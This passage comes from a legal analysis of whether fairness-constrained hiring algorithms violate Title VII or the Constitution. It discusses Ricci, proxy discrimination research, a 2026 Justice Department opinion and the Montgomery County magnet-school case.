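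But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. The New Haven candidates had already studied for months and taken the exam. Kim concludes that *Ricci* has little relevance to most changes in hiring models, because applicants do not study for a model that scores existing records.

Timing still matters. Suppose the warehouse scores this month's 200 applicants, sees that 48 men and 30 women would get places, and switches to a lottery. A man who lost his place because of the switch would have a claim much like the firefighters'. If the warehouse compares the two methods on last year's applicants and chooses the lottery before advertising the jobs, it is much closer to designing a test.

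An employer that can't avoid a disparate treatment claim might still try to prove a strong basis in evidence, but it would have to produce evidence against its own model. The warehouse's impact ratio of 0.625 would not be enough, but a failed validation study or a tested alternative that predicts equally well might be. The record of a search for better models could contain both. That evidence would help the employer defend against the men's claim, but it would also help a plaintiff who challenged the old model.

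### Measuring disparity and choosing between finished models

Calculating selection rates doesn't change anyone's result. Kim notes that employers and governments routinely collect demographic information without raising particular legal concern, and recommends auditing models after launch. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to rules that make employers study the racial effects of everything they do, but it accepts statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, which requires someone to calculate them.

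Choosing between finished models affects who gets a job. The best argument that this choice is lawful is that Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing a proven alternative with less disparity, so Congress can hardly have meant to make adopting one illegal.

Kim adds that, because of model multiplicity, there is no single correct model that a fairer one departs from, so a rejected applicant had no right to the model that would have selected him. Kim compares choosing a less discriminatory model to advertising a job more widely to attract minority applicants, which courts have allowed even though it increases competition for everyone else.

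This defence is strongest when the models perform equally well and the employer chooses between them before scoring any real applicants. It is weaker if the employer uses a loss allowance to accept a worse model, because the employer may be unable to argue that Title VII required it to use that model.

### The claim that training-time use avoids disparate treatment

Zafar and colleagues designed their covariance constraint so that the finished model does not need an applicant's race or sex. They wrote that removing these features from the decision process addresses disparate treatment, and cited *Ricci* as a warning against using them when making decisions. Vendors of hiring software advertise the same approach, and some legal scholars defend it.

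*Ricci* is a poor authority for the view that disparate treatment requires race to be an input to the score. New Haven gave everyone the same exam, marked it without regard to race and applied the same pass mark. City officials considered race only when they looked at the results by group and decided not to use them, yet the city lost.

A hypothetical in Kim's article shows the same weakness. A bigoted employer could use race during training to find close proxies for it, then build a model that excludes Black applicants without taking their race as an input. This would plainly be intentional discrimination. To do this, the employer could use the covariance method but maximise the disparity instead of minimising it. Race would be absent from the finished model in either case, so its absence can't be what makes the method lawful.

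The employer's purpose can distinguish the two models. The optimisation minimises the absolute value of the covariance, so it narrows the gap whichever group is ahead. An employer could reasonably describe this as removing an advantage rather than favouring women or Black applicants. That description doesn't fit the per-person version as Zafar and colleagues tested it, which protected only selected people in the better-off group.

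The ban on altering test results is also hard to apply to training. A constrained model gives everyone one formula and one cutoff, so on a narrow reading the employer has not altered any applicant's score. A plaintiff would answer that the employer trained an unconstrained classifier first, knew how its results differed by race, and changed the weights for that reason. The Court's remark about the 30/70 split supports the plaintiff, although New Haven would have been changing the weights of an exam that people had already taken.

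### Acting through proxies

A model that can't see an applicant's sex can still guess it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that this is how constrained training often reduces disparity. In the extreme case, some calculation $g$ recovers the protected attribute exactly from the other features, so $z=g(x)$. A rule $f$ that openly uses the attribute can then be rewritten without it:

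$$f(x,z)=f(x,g(x)).$$

The version on the right doesn't take sex as an input, but it makes exactly the same decisions. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be no less legally suspect.

When the features reveal sex only partly, the model treats people according to how typical they are of their group. Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 imaginary job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. (The printed formula gives the longer hair to the more experienced group, presumably by mistake.) Lipton and colleagues used Zafar and colleagues' code to train a model on work experience and hair length to equalise hiring rates between men and women.

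The model hired women at a slightly higher rate than men by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience, whom the old practice would have hired. It also hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

The second experiment used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, five of the 43 people whom the constraint moved from admission to rejection were women, all with features more typical of male applicants.

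*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model favours applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. A woman who wanted to work in machine learning would be disadvantaged for making an unusual choice. The warehouse has the same problem. If the performance floor is loose, the optimisation rewards career breaks, which hurts women who never took one.

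Lipton and colleagues prefer separate cutoffs. They prove that the most accurate way to meet a limit on disparity is to estimate everyone's chance of success using all the data, including group membership, and select the people for whom

$$P(y=1\mid x,z)\ge t_z,$$

where $t_z$ is the cutoff for group $z$. This selects the strongest candidates within each group, whereas a model that relies on proxies usually passes over some of them. In the admissions data, the constrained model could raise the impact ratio only from 0.71 to 0.78. Separate cutoffs reached about 1.0 with less than one percentage point of further accuracy lost.

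The comparison may be somewhat unfair to constrained training. On census income data, Lipton and colleagues found that the constraint lowered the impact ratio from 0.31 to 0.29, although Zafar and colleagues had reached near parity on much the same data. The settings or the solver may explain the difference. The proof doesn't depend on these results, but it is of little use to an employer because the method it supports is the one Congress banned for employment tests.

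The proxy problem affects legality as well as accuracy. Lipton and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to add features that predict group membership but are irrelevant to the work, since these make it easier to equalise selection rates. An employer that added hair length for this reason would struggle to justify it to a judge. If every input is job related, the model has fewer proxies for an applicant's sex, and the employer can justify each input without referring to sex.

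### Whether group-conscious training needs special justification

Some scholars assume that constrained training is disparate treatment and look for a way to justify it. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, thinks an employer's best defence is to call it a voluntary affirmative action plan under *Weber*. The employer would then need a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job, and a plan that doesn't unnecessarily harm other workers. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, see serious constitutional risks for governments that use such methods, and would defend the methods as remedies for past discrimination by the agency using them.

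Kim objects that the first question is whether the employer has discriminated at all, because it needs no excuse if it hasn't. If supervisors consistently underrate Black employees who are equally productive, a builder may drop the ratings from the training data. White applicants lose only an advantage they had no right to. A builder may also change what the model predicts. Kim cites a healthcare algorithm that used spending as a measure of illness and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, who spent less on care than equally ill white patients. Predicting chronic conditions instead greatly reduced the disparity.

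Kim is much more cautious about automated constraints, calling their status "quite uncertain". A model is more vulnerable to legal challenge the more it seems intended to produce proportional results regardless of anything else, and easier to defend if its designers can give substantive reasons for their choices. By this standard, a performance floor is easier to defend than a limit on disparity, because the limit targets a particular result, whereas the floor stops the search when the model would no longer meet the employer's needs. The floor loses this advantage if it is so low that the model reaches equal selection rates anyway.

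The optimisation also undermines part of Kim's argument about causation. Kim says that a rejected applicant can't prove that the constraint is why he was rejected, because there is no single model to compare with. But the performance-floor method produces an unconstrained classifier that can serve as the comparison. A plaintiff who obtained it could run his application through it to see whether he would have passed. Bent proposes much the same test. The employer could reply that the unconstrained classifier was never a candidate for use and that another random sample would have produced a different one. That reply is stronger against an applicant near the cutoff than against one whom nearly every unconstrained version would have selected.

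### The Justice Department's view of neutral choices

The Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite view to Kim in its June 2026 opinion. It says that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if they are "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance", and that the victims are the members of the group whose share falls. It cites an appeals court decision that applied the reasoning of *Ricci* to sex as well as race. Under this view, an employer that acts in order to select more Black applicants and fewer white ones has discriminated, whether it adjusted scores, constrained the training or picked one of two finished models.

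The Office's supporting authorities are weaker than that sentence suggests. The Office relies on *Callais*, a voting rights case about decisions by governments, and on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to hear a school admissions case. In *Inclusive Communities*, which the Office cites repeatedly, the Court said that mere awareness of race does not doom an attempt to solve a problem with race-neutral tools.

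The opinion also seems to leave an employer with two equally good models no safe choice. The Office treats refusing the less discriminatory model as a sign of intentional discrimination, but adopting it to reduce the disparity looks like acting to alter racial balance. The Office could resolve this by distinguishing an employer that removes a needless barrier from one that wants a particular racial mix, which is close to Kim's distinction, but the opinion doesn't do so.

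An employer can't dismiss the opinion, because the EEOC may follow it in deciding whom to investigate, and rejected applicants can use its arguments in private suits. The opinion also makes internal messages especially important, because an engineer's message that a model "gets us to 50% women" is better evidence for a plaintiff than anything in the code.

### The Montgomery County magnet schools

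On 19 October 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), which may clarify how far neutral rules can take group effects into account. According to the docket, the question is whether plaintiffs who claim that a neutral admissions policy targets a racial group must show that the group as a whole did worse than its share of the applicants would predict. The parents' brief is due on 10 December and the school board's on 19 January 2027.

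The case concerns four selective middle schools in Maryland. In 2013–14, Black and Hispanic children made up nearly half of the district's students but held less than 15% of the places at these schools. Asian American children, who were 15% of students, held nearly half of the places. The district began screening all fifth graders and comparing test scores among schools with similar poverty levels. A group of Asian American parents sued in 2020, arguing that the changes were meant to reduce their children's share of the places.

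During the pandemic the district replaced that system with a lottery. Children enter it if their grades, reading levels and test scores are high enough, but test scores are still compared with those at schools with similar poverty levels. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) explains that children in affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores to qualify. The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes the lottery as race-blind and says the pandemic made the old in-person exam impossible.

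The trial judge dismissed the parents' case against the lottery. At the two schools in the north of the county, Asian American children made up 16.5% of applicants and about 30% of those who got places, so the judge saw no disparate impact. She also found nothing in the complaint to suggest that officials had adopted the lottery to discriminate. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, upheld the dismissal. It was bound by its 2023 decision in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, a similar case about a Virginia high school.

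The parents say that comparing a group's results with its share of applicants lets a government set a racial target, hit it and avoid any inquiry into its motives. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, agrees, and thinks the approach would allow discrimination against Asian Americans and other minorities. The main argument on the other side came from a judge in the Virginia case, who argued that if courts compared each policy with the one before it, the old results would become a minimum, and governments could hardly ever fix a policy with an unintended disparate impact.

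Whether men lose out when the warehouse replaces its model with a lottery depends on the comparison. Their expected share of the places falls from 62% to 50%, which is a loss compared with the old model but equals their share of the applicants.

If the school board wins, a public employer that adopts a less discriminatory model will have a good defence to a constitutional claim, provided that no group's share of those selected falls below its share of applicants. If the parents win, plaintiffs could go straight to the question of purpose, and a training objective that minimises a racial gap would be unusually clear evidence of what the builder intended. The Court could still leave open whether wanting to reduce a disparity is a discriminatory purpose. Even if the parents win in the Court, they could lose again in the lower courts, because the trial judge also rejected their claim about intent.

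The case concerns schools and the Constitution, which restricts governments, not private employers. Title VII protects each individual, so a man who proves that an employer rejected him because of his sex doesn't also have to show that men as a group did badly. A victory for the school board would therefore give a private employer little direct protection. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the decision could still affect disparate impact in employment, and lawyers on both sides would try to apply its reasoning there.

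### What separates safer uses from riskier ones

| Use of race or sex | Ban on altering test results | Kim's view | The Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring selection rates | Doesn't apply | Lawful | Objects to rules that force employers to do it |
| Choosing between finished models before use | Probably doesn't apply | Usually lawful | Discrimination if the aim is to alter racial balance |
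| Constraining training | Unclear | Uncertain, and depends on the reasons | Discrimination if the aim is to alter racial balance |
| Separate cutoffs or adjusted scores | Applies if the model is a test | Probably unlawful if the aim is proportional results | Discrimination |

Neither Kim nor the Office thinks that keeping race out of the finished model is enough to make it lawful. Both consider why the employer used race, though they disagree about which reasons are acceptable, and under *Ricci* the timing matters too. Unless courts adopt the Office's view, an employer is safer if it uses only job-related inputs, settles on a model before it scores real applicants and sees who would be hired, does not aim for a fixed proportion, and stops reducing disparity when performance would suffer. It also helps if the employer would have made the same change had the disparity run the other way.

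A cautious builder can use constrained training to find problems without deploying the constrained model. In the warehouse, the constraint shrinks the weight on work history, so the builder can identify that input as a source of the disparity. The builder can then ask whether the difference between success rates of 90% and 84% justifies using work history. If the employer decides that it doesn't, the builder can drop that input and train a model on the remaining ones without the constraint. A rejected man could still object that nobody would have questioned work history if it hadn't disadvantaged women. But the warehouse could answer with evidence about the job, and it wouldn't have to explain weights chosen for their effect on women's selection rate.
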